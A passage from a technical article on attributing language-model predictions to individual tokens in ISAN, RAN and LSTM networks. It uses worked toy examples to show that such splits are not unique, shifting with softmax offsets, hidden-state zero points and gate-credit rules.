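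Here $(y)$ denotes the entry for candidate $y$. The first factor is the character's overall frequency, the second adjusts it for the previous character, and so on. A contribution close to zero for every candidate has little effect because it multiplies everything by about 1. Traditional n-gram models with back-off instead add frequency estimates from strings of several lengths, giving the shorter ones less weight. Each of their terms is therefore an estimate in its own right, whereas a term in the ISAN has meaning only as an adjustment to the terms nearer the prediction.

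Training does not directly optimize for pair frequencies, but it probably leads to the match indirectly. Apart from the term for the initial state, the sum of the intercepts and the newest few contributions is also what the network would predict if it had read only those characters. Whenever training starts from the initial state, the network has to predict from these short sums, and after a single character it can do no better than reproduce the pair frequencies.

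The match has been shown only for single characters and pairs. For most characters, the published comparison shows only that the contribution predicts the next character better than a guess that ignores the previous one.

The offsets also group characters in a way that a reader would recognize. The hidden state has 216 entries, but the 27 logits depend on only 27 directions in it. Along those directions, the vowels have offsets similar to one another, and so do the consonants, while the offset of the space is unlike either group's. The offsets show hardly any such grouping along the other 189 directions, where their size depends mainly on how common the character is. This part of an offset does not affect the very next prediction, and can affect later ones only after a later character's matrix moves it into the 27 directions.

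### How far back the contributions reach

Readers expect nearby text to matter more than distant text, at least on average, and in the ISAN it does. Averaged over the training text, the norm of a contribution shrinks exponentially with distance, quickly for the first ten characters or so and more slowly after that. Within each range, each further character multiplies the norm by about the same factor.

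A contribution can fade at two rates when it has two parts that fade differently. Suppose one part starts at 10 and halves every two characters, while another starts at 1 and halves every twenty. The first part is larger at the start, but after ten characters it has fallen to 0.31, below the second part's 0.71. Foerster and colleagues hypothesize that the fast rate reflects how information fades within a word, and the slow rate how it fades across words and sentences.

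They also measured how well the network predicts from only its most recent contributions. Predictions improve quickly as the history grows from zero to ten characters, then level off. This result is more informative than the average norm, because a contribution that raised all the logits equally would add to the norm without improving any prediction.

Ten characters is a little under two English words. In "_annual_reve", the characters of "_annual" are the sixth to the twelfth most recent, so even this showpiece example barely extends beyond the ten-character range in which extra history helps on average. Where the contributions match what a reader would expect, the match mostly concerns nearby characters.

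The impulse-response model of Pachitariu and Sahani takes words as input and can use information from further back, since a few of its entries retain information for up to 50 words. This is a timescale, the distance at which 37% of a word's effect is left, and it equals $-1/\log r$ words for an entry with the value $r$. Pachitariu and Sahani think the many entries with short timescales are used for local grammar and those with values close to 1 represent the topic of the text. They compare this with caches, which raise the probability of recent words and, in their experiments, also stopped helping beyond 50 to 100 words.

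The entries that scored 60.8% on the sentence-completion test have shorter memories. They belong to the variant trained on the Gutenberg novels, in which 384 of the 512 entries had to stay between 0.7 and 1. After training, most of these were between 0.7 and 0.9, which corresponds to timescales of 3 to 10 words. The other 128 entries were set to zero for the test. Because the readout is linear, this is equivalent to splitting each logit by entry instead of by word and keeping only the slow entries' share.

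Guessing would get 20% of the sentences right, while n-gram models get about 40% and people about 90%. An earlier version of the network, in which every entry started at 0.9 and could then change, got 54.8% using all its entries. So the slow share of the contributions appears to be good at choosing words that suit the sense of a sentence. This is some of the best evidence that a part of the sum can carry meaning, because it comes from a whole existing test instead of a few chosen examples. But the score pools all the earlier words, so we can't use it to check whether the credit given to any one word is right.

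The scores leave out the softmax denominators, because setting entries to zero could badly distort them. This does not affect the comparison at the blank, where all five candidates have the same context and the denominator would cancel. Any words scored after the blank have a different context for each candidate, so their denominators would not cancel and omitting them could affect the comparison.

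### The arrows of the recurrent additive network

Lee and colleagues illustrate the RAN with arrows that run from each word to its most influential predecessor. In their four example sentences, many of the arrows match links that a linguist would draw. The arrows link verbs to their subjects and objects, including those joined by "and", and link nouns inside a relative clause to the noun that the clause describes.

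The rule behind the arrows uses only the weights that the gates give to each earlier word. Each entry of the hidden state has its own weight, a number between 0 and 1. If $w_j^t(m)$ is the weight of word $j$ in entry $m$ after the network has read word $t$, the arrow from word $t$ points to

$$v_t = \underset{j}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \max_m \; w_j^t(m).$$

In other words, the arrow goes to whichever earlier word has the largest weight in any single entry.

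Besides these weights, a word's contribution to the logits depends on its vector and the readout, both of which the rule ignores. Suppose one earlier word has a weight of 0.9 in an entry where its vector is 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.5 in an entry where its vector is 3. If the readout multiplies both by 1, the first contributes 0.09 and the second 1.5. The arrow points to the first word, although the second contributes about 17 times as much.

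Taking the maximum over entries is also a problem because the networks in these experiments have between 650 and 2,048 entries in a layer. A word that keeps a weight of 0.95 in one entry and has none in the others is chosen over a word that keeps 0.9 in every entry. The rule also produces an arrow for every word with a predecessor, however little any predecessor matters. And since the weights are taken after the network has read the word at the start of the arrow, an arrow from a verb to its subject helps explain the prediction of the word after the verb, not the prediction of the verb itself.

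The arrows are still evidence about memory. In these sentences, part of what the network stored when it read the subject is nearly intact when it reaches the verb, as we would want from a network that keeps track of grammar. Lee and colleagues call the illustration "only a glimpse" of what the network captures.

### Later tests, on words

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the ISAN's text examples, and the later work described here doesn't show whether the contributions are sensible. A public reimplementation of the ISAN reports results only for counting nested parentheses, a toy task from Foerster and colleagues' original paper. Most later work uses the ISAN for other purposes. Peng and colleagues prove that weighted finite-state automata, simple machines that score a text by the paths it can take through a fixed set of states, can compute the hidden state of a single-layer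 ISAN. Golowich and colleagues use the ISAN as a theoretical model of modern language models. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), cites it as an example of a network built to be interpretable.

The nearest thing to a second test comes from Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, which does not cite the ISAN. They start from the LSTM and a related gated network, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, and simplify each one until its update has the form

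$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + g(x_t).$$

This is the ISAN's update, with $A(x_t)$ as the transition matrix and $g(x_t)$ as the offset. The difference is that a formula computes both from the word's vector, so the network doesn't have to store a separate matrix for every word. That makes large vocabularies practical. The simplified networks also predict nearly as well as the originals, as these perplexities show:

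| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 110.1 | 136.8 | 113.3 |
| simplified GRU | 111.1 | 140.2 | 115.2 |
| LSTM | 109.8 | 140.4 | 112.4 |
| simplified LSTM | 113.2 | 142.5 | 112.6 |

All four are modest networks. The LSTMs that Lee and colleagues used for comparison had perplexities of around 80 on the Penn Treebank.

To test whether the terms of the sum make sense, Sun and Lu trained the networks to label film reviews as positive or negative. They extracted 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives from the vocabulary and put "not" in front of each. As with "hot dog", the matrix of the second word can change the contribution of the first. In the simplified GRU and LSTM, the contribution of "not" generally has the opposite sign to the adjective's own score. As a reader would expect, "not" counts against a film when "good" follows and in its favor when "bad"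 follows. This is firmer evidence than a single phrase because it covers 120 adjectives, which were selected automatically.

The form of the update isn't enough to produce this result. A third network, which Sun and Lu derived in the same way from an ordinary recurrent network, failed to reverse the negative adjectives. In a version of the task with five grades from very negative to very positive, even the better networks at first handled "very" much worse than "not", perhaps because "very" occurs 1,729 times in the training data and "not" 4,601 times. The expected pattern, with "very" strengthening an adjective and "not" weakening it, appeared after the networks were trained to predict the label from the average of all the hidden states instead of the last one.

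The scores within a single sentence can still look odd. One example contains "never" and "loses". "Never" has a strongly negative score by itself, and the strings that begin with it mostly have positive scores, which suits "never loses". But "loses" by itself also has a strongly positive score, which few readers would expect.

Sun and Lu also trained networks in which only the first word of the context adds an offset. Every later word acts only through its matrix, so the formula for contributions attributes everything except the intercepts to the first word. The GRU version predicted worse with this change, with a perplexity of 138.8 on the Penn Treebank against 111.1 when every word adds an offset. The LSTM version lost much less, with 117.0 against 113.2. A network can therefore predict almost as well as one in which every word adds an offset, even when the formula assigns all the contributions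 to a word that few readers would choose.

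## Is there only one way to split a prediction?

Sun and Lu moved all the credit to the first word by training a new network, which was somewhat less accurate. We can also change the credit without losing accuracy, by rewriting the numbers inside a network so that the contributions change in size or even in sign while every probability stays the same for every text. One way to do this exploits the softmax and has simple remedies, but they don't help with another way, which exploits the hidden state.

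### Adding a number to every logit

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. In the "dog, loud" example, suppose "dog" added 5 more to each logit, so that it contributed 7 to "bark", 4 to "meow" and 5.5 to "run" instead of 2, −1 and 0.5. The probabilities would stay the same, but "dog" would now seem to make "meow" more likely, when before it seemed to make it less likely.

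Each past token's contribution can shift by a different amount without changing the prediction. In an ISAN, we can add the same row of numbers, $u$, to every row of the readout matrix. This raises all the logits by $u\,h_t$, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it changes each token's contribution by $u$ times the offset carried forward from that token. In the main network of Foerster and colleagues, $u$ has 216 numbers, and we can choose all of them freely without changing any probability.

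*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this can mislead a reader. In the paper's models, each feature has one curve per class, and the logit of a class is the sum of the heights of its curves. Multi-class logistic regression is the case where all the curves are straight lines. A toy example with three classes, A, B and C, and a single feature has six versions of the curves. All three curves rise in one version, fall in another and oscillate in a third, but all six versions give identical predictions. Because there is only one feature, the actual probabilities can also be plotted. As the feature increases, A becomes steadily more likely while B and C become less likely, yet one of the six versions would persuade most readers that B becomes more likely too.

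They pick one version using two rules, which they call axioms. Under the axiom of monotonicity, where a class's curve rises, the log of that class's probability must not fall on average over the data points with that value of the feature, and where the curve falls, it must not rise on average. The axiom of smoothness requires the version whose curves vary least, as measured by the squares of their slopes and jumps, which avoids unnecessary jumps.

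A method called API (Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability) finds this version for a model that is already trained. Let $\Delta f_k$ be the step in the curve of class $k$ from one value of the feature to the next. The method may add one number, $\Delta g$, to the steps of all the classes, and it chooses the number that minimizes

$$\sum_k (\Delta f_k + \Delta g)^2$$

while giving no class a step in the wrong direction. Without that condition, the best choice would be minus the mean of the steps, $-\overline{\Delta f}$. With it, the answer is

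$$\Delta g = \max\bigl(-\Delta f_{J^+},\ \min(-\overline{\Delta f},\ -\Delta f_{J^-})\bigr),$$

where $J^+$ is the class whose log probability rises least on average and $J^-$ is the one whose log probability falls least. So the method subtracts the mean unless that would give some class the wrong sign, in which case it stops at the point where that class gets zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable number always exists. The reason is that the softmax preserves order: if a feature raises one logit more than another, it also multiplies the first class's probability by a larger factor.

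A word is a feature that goes from absent to present, so it has only one step. For "dog" the step is (2, −1, 0.5), the mean is 0.5, and the method gives (1.5, −1.5, 0). The condition would matter if "dog" added 0.8 to "run" instead of 0.5. Subtracting the mean, now 0.6, would give "run" a credit of +0.2, even though "dog" would lower the probability of "run" from 0.58 to 0.44 without "loud" and from 0.38 to 0.23 with it. API subtracts 0.8 instead, which gives "run" a credit of zero.

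The monotonicity axiom has to use an average because the direction of a word's effect can depend on context. "Loud" raises the probability of "meow" by itself and lowers it after "dog", so no single number for "loud" has the right sign in both cases. The chosen version also depends on which data we average over.

Zhang and colleagues apply the method to records of all live births in the United States in 2011, nearly four million. The model sorts infants into twelve classes: alive, ten causes of death, and other causes. Plots of such models usually show every class relative to a base class, here "alive". In those plots, the curves for all the causes of death fall as birth weight rises to 3,000 grams, so low weight appears to raise every risk in much the same way. A medical expert found this misleading and asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death". After API, the curves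 differ. The smallest babies are less likely to die in accidents, and only slightly more likely to die of sudden unexpected infant death. The risk from congenital malformations peaks at about 1.5 kilograms.

The original plots correctly show the log-odds of each cause against survival, but they can mislead a reader who takes them for probabilities. Suppose that, between normal and very low weights, the chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.50 and the chance of a fatal accident falls from 0.0010 to 0.0008. The odds of a fatal accident against survival rise from 1 to 990 to 1 to 625, even though a fatal accident has become less likely.

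### Subtracting the mean, or naming a rival

Next-token prediction has two simpler fixes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that an input with the same weight for every class has no effect on the softmax, and suggests subtracting the mean over the classes from each weight. This removes the arbitrary 5, turning both (2, −1, 0.5) and (7, 4, 5.5) into (1.5, −1.5, 0).

Training sometimes brings the mean to zero by itself. Many models are trained with a penalty on the squares of their weights, and among sets of weights that give the same predictions, the penalty is smallest when the mean is zero. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, prove a general result of this kind for models of DNA and proteins, where different parameters can also give the same predictions. They warn that a penalty also changes the predictions, whereas a subtraction after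 training doesn't.

The mean counts unlikely candidates as much as likely ones, which is a drawback when there are many candidates. After the subtraction, the credit for "bark" is the average of its log-odds credits against every candidate, itself included, which here are 0, 3 and 1.5. Adding a fourth candidate, "teapot", whose logit "dog" lowers by 5, raises the credit for "bark" from 1.5 to 2.875, even if "teapot" never had any real chance of coming next. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all the candidates are this unlikely.

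The other fix is to compare each candidate with one specified rival. When "bark" is compared with "meow", "dog" still gets a credit of 3 in the new version, since 7 − 4 is also 3. Adding more candidates doesn't change this number, but there is a separate answer for every rival.

Getting a different split for each alternative word may be an advantage. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) argue that a language model's choice of word involves many decisions at once, including part of speech, tense and meaning, and that a single set of credits mixes the evidence for all of them. Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continues with "barking". Ordinary methods tend to credit the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" and little else. The credit goes to "dog" when "barking"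 is compared with "crying", and to "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

GPT-2's logits don't split exactly among its inputs, so Yin and Neubig adapted three approximate methods to explain the difference between the outputs for two words instead of the output for one. They tested these contrastive methods on pairs of sentences where a grammatical rule shows which earlier word should matter. For instance, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". The contrastive credits generally matched these words better than the ordinary ones, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the relevant word was further away.

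They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based one and 65.6% with its contrastive version, so naming the rival word helped only slightly. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students with contrastive explanations were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

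Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, subtract in the same way but start from a sum closer to the ISAN's. They work with transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, and add up the amounts that earlier tokens contribute to a logit at each layer. In one example, GPT-2 has to choose between "has" and "have", and their method attributes most of the choice to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. Three methods based on gradients or on erasing words did not pick out "report", and their results differed from one another.

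In an exact split, the subtraction is exact as well, and the freedom in the softmax is gone.

### Moving the zero point of the hidden state

Credit also depends on where we set a scale's zero, as it did for length in the film-review classifier. API doesn't determine where the zero should be, because its axioms constrain the steps in a curve but not its height. In an ISAN, the relevant zero is that of the hidden state, and the predictions don't determine it either.

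Suppose we add the same vector $c$ to the hidden state at every step, so that $h'_t = h_t + c$. This is like restating a temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius. Substituting $h_{t-1} = h'_{t-1} - c$ into the update gives

$$h'_t = W_{x_t} h'_{t-1} + \bigl(b_{x_t} + c - W_{x_t} c\bigr).$$

This is also an ISAN, with the same transition matrices. The offset of each token $x$ becomes $b_x + c - W_x c$, and the start state becomes $h_0 + c$. The readout would now include an extra $W_{ro}\,c$, so we subtract that from the intercepts, which become $b_{ro} - W_{ro}\,c$. The two networks compute the same logits for every text.

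We can also check this from the contributions. Let $P_s = W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_s}$ be the product of the matrices from token $s$ to the newest one, with $P_{t+1}$ the identity matrix. The contribution of token $s$ becomes

$$\kappa_s^t + W_{ro} P_{s+1}\, c - W_{ro} P_s\, c.$$

When we sum over all the tokens, each product except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $W_{ro}\,c - W_{ro} P_1\, c$ remains. The start state's term has grown by $W_{ro} P_1\, c$ and the intercepts have shrunk by $W_{ro}\,c$, so the total is unchanged.

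The smallest example has one entry in the hidden state and two tokens. Token "a" halves the state and adds 1. Token "b" multiplies it by 0.8 and adds nothing. The start state is 0 and the readout is 1, so after "a b" the logit is 0.8. These are three ways to split it:

| shift | credit of "a" | credit of "b" | start state | constant | logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
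| $c = 1$ | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.8 |
| $c = -2$ | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

With $c = 1$, for example, the offset of "a" becomes 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and "b" then multiplies it by 0.8 to give 1.2. Depending on the row, "a" gets credit for more than the whole logit, all of it or none of it, and the credit for "b" can be positive, negative or zero.

This follows from the definitions and is not a published finding. Foerster and colleagues describe a rival method as exact but not unique, and their own method is also exact but not unique. Experiments would be needed to measure how far apart the zero points of separately trained networks lie in practice.

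In the last row, "a" gets zero credit because the shift $c = -2$ moves the zero point to the resting state of "a", the state that reading "a" leaves unchanged. That state is 2, since half of 2 plus 1 is 2. A token has exactly one resting state whenever $I - W_x$ is invertible, where $I$ is the identity matrix. We can then put the zero point there, and the token gets zero credit in every text. In general we can do this for only one token at a time. Removing all the offsets at once requires the extra hidden-state entry that Golowich and colleagues use.

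The split depends on the choice of zero point because the network forgets earlier inputs. If every transition matrix were the identity, the network would add up its offsets, $c - W_x c$ would be zero, and moving the zero point would not change any token's credit. But "b" moves the state a fifth of the way toward zero, so the effect credited to "b" depends on where zero is.

The prediction can still be split in more than one way if we use log-odds instead of logits. If the example had a second candidate whose logit was always 0, the log-odds between the two candidates would be 0.8, with the same three splits. Subtracting the mean of the two logits would halve every number in the table, but the splits would still disagree.

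A change of basis, by contrast, does not change any input's contribution. Foerster and colleagues multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix $M$ to separate the part that affects the next prediction from the rest. The offsets become $M b_x$, the transition matrices become $M W_x M^{-1}$, and the readout becomes $W_{ro} M^{-1}$. In each contribution, every $M$ cancels with an $M^{-1}$.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models of a broad class always give the same probabilities, then under certain conditions the vectors from which they compute their logits are the same up to an invertible linear map. They handle intercepts by attaching a constant 1 to the vector. A linear map of this longer vector can shift the original entries as well as mix them, so the theorem allows the two models' vectors to differ in both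 basis and zero point. It also requires more candidate tokens than entries in the vector. Most word vocabularies meet this condition, but the ISAN with 27 characters and 216 entries does not, so the theorem guarantees even less for that model.

The closest published parallel concerns which input value counts as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that recognize handwritten digits. One takes pixels with values from 0 to 1. The other takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, with the first-layer intercepts adjusted so that the two networks give identical outputs. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient, a common way to assign credit, still gives different results for the two networks. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a reference image to the actual one, also gives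 different results if the reference is an image of zeros. The results agree if the reference is an image filled with the darkest value in the data, because that value shifts with the pixels. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a single number, the results differed even with this reference.

### Choosing a reference

A defender of the contributions can reply that credit is always relative to a reference, and that it becomes definite once we state the reference. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) builds its method on this idea. The method explains how the output for an input differs from the output for a reference, and the paper advises users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" It uses a blank background for digits, and either the average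 frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA. It also points out that multiplying an input by its gradient amounts to using a reference of zeros, even if nobody chose it.

In an ISAN, the reference is a state, $r$. Choosing it means setting $c = -r$, and the offset of token $x$ becomes

$$(W_x r + b_x) - r.$$

The part in parentheses is the state the network reaches if it reads $x$ in the reference state $r$. A token's credit therefore measures how far the token would move the network from $r$, carried forward to the logits.

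In the "annual revenue" example, the reference and the start state were both zero, so leaving out "_annual" was the same as starting the text at "_reve". With another reference, leaving out "_annual" and the start state's term would give the prediction the model makes when it starts in that reference state and reads "_reve", and the top letter might not change from "n" to "r".

Three candidates for the reference state give the following credit in the small example. The average state is the average over a long random text with equal numbers of "a" and "b".

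| reference state | credit of "a" | credit of "b" | what credit measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| start state (0) | 0.8 | 0 | departure from having read nothing |
| average state (1.43) | 0.23 | −0.29 | departure from a typical state |
| resting state of "a" (2) | 0 | −0.4 | departure from having read only "a" for a long time |

Using the start state as the reference simplifies the split. The start state's own term becomes zero, the constant equals the logits before any text, and the rest of the prediction is divided among the tokens. But the network is in that state only at the beginning of a text, when it is predicting how texts begin, so it may be an odd reference for a word in the middle of a paragraph.

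The average state is probably the most natural reference for this example, since "a" pushes the state above average and "b" pulls it below. But the average of many states may be a state that no text produces. If the zero point is moved, the start state and the average state move with it, so each still refers to the same state as before, while "the zero vector" now refers to a different one.

Biologists face the same choice. Posfai and colleagues describe an additive model of how strongly a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and write its parameters in three ways. A parameter is a letter's deviation from average binding if the reference is the average sequence, the effect of a mutation if the reference is a particular natural sequence, and the loss from not having the best letter if the reference is the strongest-binding sequence. The difference between two letters in the same position is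 the same in all three cases. This isn't guaranteed in an ISAN, because replacing a token also replaces a matrix, and the reference affects how much of the resulting change is credited to the token itself and how much to the tokens before it.

Another method is to replace the input instead of changing the hidden state directly. This compares only the network's predictions, so the zero point of the hidden state can't affect the result. However, it is hard to find a replacement input that carries no information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to fill in tokens hidden behind a special mask, so the mask comes to mean "no information at this position". A recurrent network trained only to predict the next token has no such symbol.

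*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over every token that could have stood in the same place, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. A token's credit is the log of the ratio of the response's probability with the actual token to its probability under this average. Each credit has a clear meaning, but the credits need not add up to a meaningful total. In the small example, suppose "a" and "b" are equally likely in both places, and average logits instead of probabilities for simplicity. Knowing the first token raises the logit by 0.4 and knowing the second lowers it by 0.35, so the credits total +0.05, but the actual logit, 0.8, is 0.025 below the average over all four possible texts.

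The Shapley value, a technique from game theory, reveals the tokens one at a time, records how the average prediction changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to predictions with several classes. It uses the logs of ratios between probabilities, so adding the same number to all the logits has no effect. The paper proves that this is the only way to assign credit so that the credits sum to the total change in the prediction, interchangeable inputs get equal credit, and the credit for a combination of models is the same combination of their separate credits.

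The theorem gives a single split only once the average prediction is fixed, and a different collection of texts would give a different average and different credit. The calculation also needs an average prediction for every subset of the tokens, which means about a million subsets for a text of 20 tokens. For "a b", the calculation is short and gives "a" a credit of 0.36 and "b" a credit of −0.39. So "b", which adds nothing to the hidden state and gets no credit from the original formula, now has slightly more influence than "a".

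## What credit goes to a word that acts by changing how other words count?

In the example with tokens "a" and "b", "b" adds nothing to the hidden state, but reading it still lowers the logit from 1 to 0.8 because its matrix shrinks the contribution from "a". Every token in an ISAN can act through both its offset and its matrix, but its own credit includes only the effect of its offset. The effect of its matrix is counted in the credit of the tokens before it, as in "hot dog".

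This hardly matters for "b", which only makes the network forget a little, but it matters more for a word like "not", which mainly changes what other words mean.

### "Not good" and "good not"

Consider an ISAN that scores reviews and knows two words. Its hidden state has two entries, $v$ and $n$. The readout is $v$, so $v$ is the score, while $n$ records that the last word was "not". The start state and the intercept are zero. The matrices and offsets are

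$$W_{\text{good}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_{\text{good}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{not}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_{\text{not}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

"Good" adds 1 to the score, but first subtracts 2 if the word before it was "not". "Not" flips the sign of the score so far and sets $n$ to 1.

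"Good" alone scores 1. In "not good", "not" moves the network's state from (0, 0) to (0, 1). "Good" then turns (0, 1) into (−2, 0) and adds (1, 0), so the score is −1. In "good not", "not" moves the state from (1, 0) to (−1, 1), and the score is again −1. But the contributions differ. In "not good", "not" gets −2 and "good" gets +1, as most readers would expect. In "good not", "good" gets −1 and "not" gets 0.

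Deleting "not" from either text leaves "good" and raises the score from −1 to 1, so by this measure the effect of "not" is −2 in both. Subtracting the contribution of "not" also gives an effect of −2 in "not good", but its contribution in "good not" is zero. Subtraction removes only a word's offset, whereas deletion also removes its matrix. The two methods agree for the first word of a text when the start state is zero, because that word's matrix then multiplies zero.

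A drawback of deletion is that the effects don't add up to the score. Deleting "good" leaves "not", which scores 0, so the effect of "good" is −1. The two effects total −3, while the score is −1, because both effects include the words' joint effect.

Another exact split credits each word with the change in the score when the network reads it. In "not good", the score stays at 0 after "not" and falls to −1 after "good". In "good not", it rises to 1 and then falls to −1. These changes always add up to the final score, since each one starts where the last one ended.

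| text | method | "not" | "good" | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | contribution | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| "not good" | change in score | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "not good" | deletion | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| "good not" | contribution | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "good not" | change in score | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| "good not" | deletion | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The two exact splits disagree about every word in both texts. The change in the logits at step $t$ is

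$$W_{ro}\,h_t - W_{ro}\,h_{t-1} = W_{ro}\,b_{x_t} + W_{ro}\,(W_{x_t} - I)\,h_{t-1},$$

so it credits a word with its offset and also with what its matrix does to the current logits. This seems fairer to "not" in "good not". In "not good", however, it is the matrix for "good" that turns the stored "not" into −2, so "good" takes the blame.

Crediting each letter with the change in the logit avoids the zero-point problem, because it uses only the logits. It suits a running score like this one, and an early method for LSTMs uses a similar sum of changes. It suits next-letter prediction less well, because the logits at different steps are predictions about different places in the text. In "_annual_reve", the logit of "n" should be high after "_an", because the next letter is "n", and drop later in the word. The split would credit letters with these changes, although they have nothing to do with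 predicting the "n" in "revenue".

### Words that open and close gates

In a RAN, a word changes how other words count through gates instead of matrices. In the "river bank" example, the split gave "river" no credit for lowering the input gate for "bank". A word whose own vector is zero, and which acts only by opening or closing gates, has a contribution of zero in every text.

Some methods for explaining LSTMs adopt the same rule on purpose. They pass credit back from the output through the network, so they have to divide it wherever the network multiplies a gate by some content. If the gate is 0.25 and the content is 4, the product is 1, and arithmetic doesn't determine how much of that 1 belongs to each. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares four rules. One gives all the credit to the content, and another gives half to each. The other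 two divide it in proportion to the inputs of the gate and the content, one using their signed values and the other their absolute values.

Some researchers favor giving all the credit to the content, because gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. They also argue mathematically, measuring credit from the nearest point where the product of gate and content is zero. A gate of this kind never closes completely, so the product can be zero only if the content is zero. At the nearest such point, the gate keeps its actual value and only the content changes, so the content accounts for the whole difference in the product.

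Another possible reference is a gate of 0.5. With the content kept at 4, lowering the gate from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the product from 2 to 1, so the gate gets a credit of −1. This reference would make sense for "river bank", where we want to know what "river" did to the gate.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies the LSTM rule to transformers, treating the attention weight as the gate. *MambaLRP* (2024), a method for a newer kind of recurrent network, instead splits the credit equally between the two factors multiplied at a gate.

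Some experimental evidence supports giving gates no credit. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 sentences from film reviews and deleted up to five words from each, in order of the credit each rule gave them. If a rule assigns credit correctly, deleting the words that most support a correct label should quickly make the network less accurate. With the rule that gives all the credit to the content, the method did as well as the best alternatives. The other three rules did about as badly as deleting words at random. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gives gates no credit, citing earlier evidence that the method works poorly on LSTMs when gates receive credit.

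These results count against three ways of sharing credit with a gate, but they don't show that a word deserves no credit for changing a gate's value. Arras and colleagues avoid that question in another experiment, where they trained LSTMs to add two numbers from a longer sequence. In the usual version of this task, a separate marker shows which numbers to add. The marker adds nothing to the sum itself, but without it the number next to it would be ignored, so its only role is to change how another input counts. Arras and colleagues removed the markers and put the two numbers in a separate input column, because "in general it is unclear" what credit a marker should get.

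Both Arras and colleagues and *RUDDER* (2018) also describe altered LSTMs in which the gates receive only the network's earlier output, so the newest token can affect the gates only indirectly, through that output, one step later. *RUDDER* warns that giving the gates no credit may lead to inconsistencies, because the network may still use them.

### The credit of the space character

The ISAN trained on Wikipedia text is another example of the same problem. Foerster and colleagues set every contribution to zero except those of the space character and measured how well the network could still predict the next letter. More than three letters into a word, the median loss was below 1 bit per character, so the network gave the actual next character a probability above 0.5 in at least half of these cases.

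This looks impossible, because the space is the same before every word. The explanation lies in what happens to its offset afterward. After "_reve", the contribution of the space is

$$W_{ro}\, W_e\, W_v\, W_e\, W_r\, b_{\_}.$$

In the space's contribution, only the offset $b_{\_}$ comes from the space itself. The matrices come from the four letters after it, so changing the "v" to an "a" changes the contribution even though the offset stays the same.

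A toy version has two candidates for the next letter, "a" and "o", whose logits are the two entries of the hidden state. The space sets the state to (4, 0). The letter "c" leaves it unchanged, and "d" swaps the two entries. After "_c", the logits are 4 and 0, so "a" has a probability of 0.98, as in "cat". After "_d", they are 0 and 4, so "o" has a probability of 0.98, as in "dog". The space gets all the credit both times because "c" and "d" have no offset, even though the prediction changes only with the choice between "c" and "d".

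The experiment shows that the space's offset carries much of the network's record of the current word. This is plausibly because nearly every word follows a space, so the letters almost always have the offset to act on.

Foerster and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing only the contributions of the space. They take both tests as evidence that the space is disproportionately important, especially at the beginning of a word. This is reasonable at the beginning, because few letters have changed the offset yet and knowing that a new word has started is useful in itself. Later in the word, the number measures the importance of the offset together with all the matrices that have acted on it.

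### Counting brackets

Sometimes the matrices, not the contributions, explain all of a network's behavior. Foerster and colleagues trained an ISAN to count nested parentheses and report fully reverse-engineering its solution. A hand-built network for a simple version of the task shows why the matrices can be enough.

The network has to report whether the current depth is 0, 1 or 2. Its hidden state has one entry for each depth, with a 1 in the entry for the current depth and zeros elsewhere, and the readout copies these entries to the logits. It starts at (1, 0, 0). The matrices are

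$$W_{(} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

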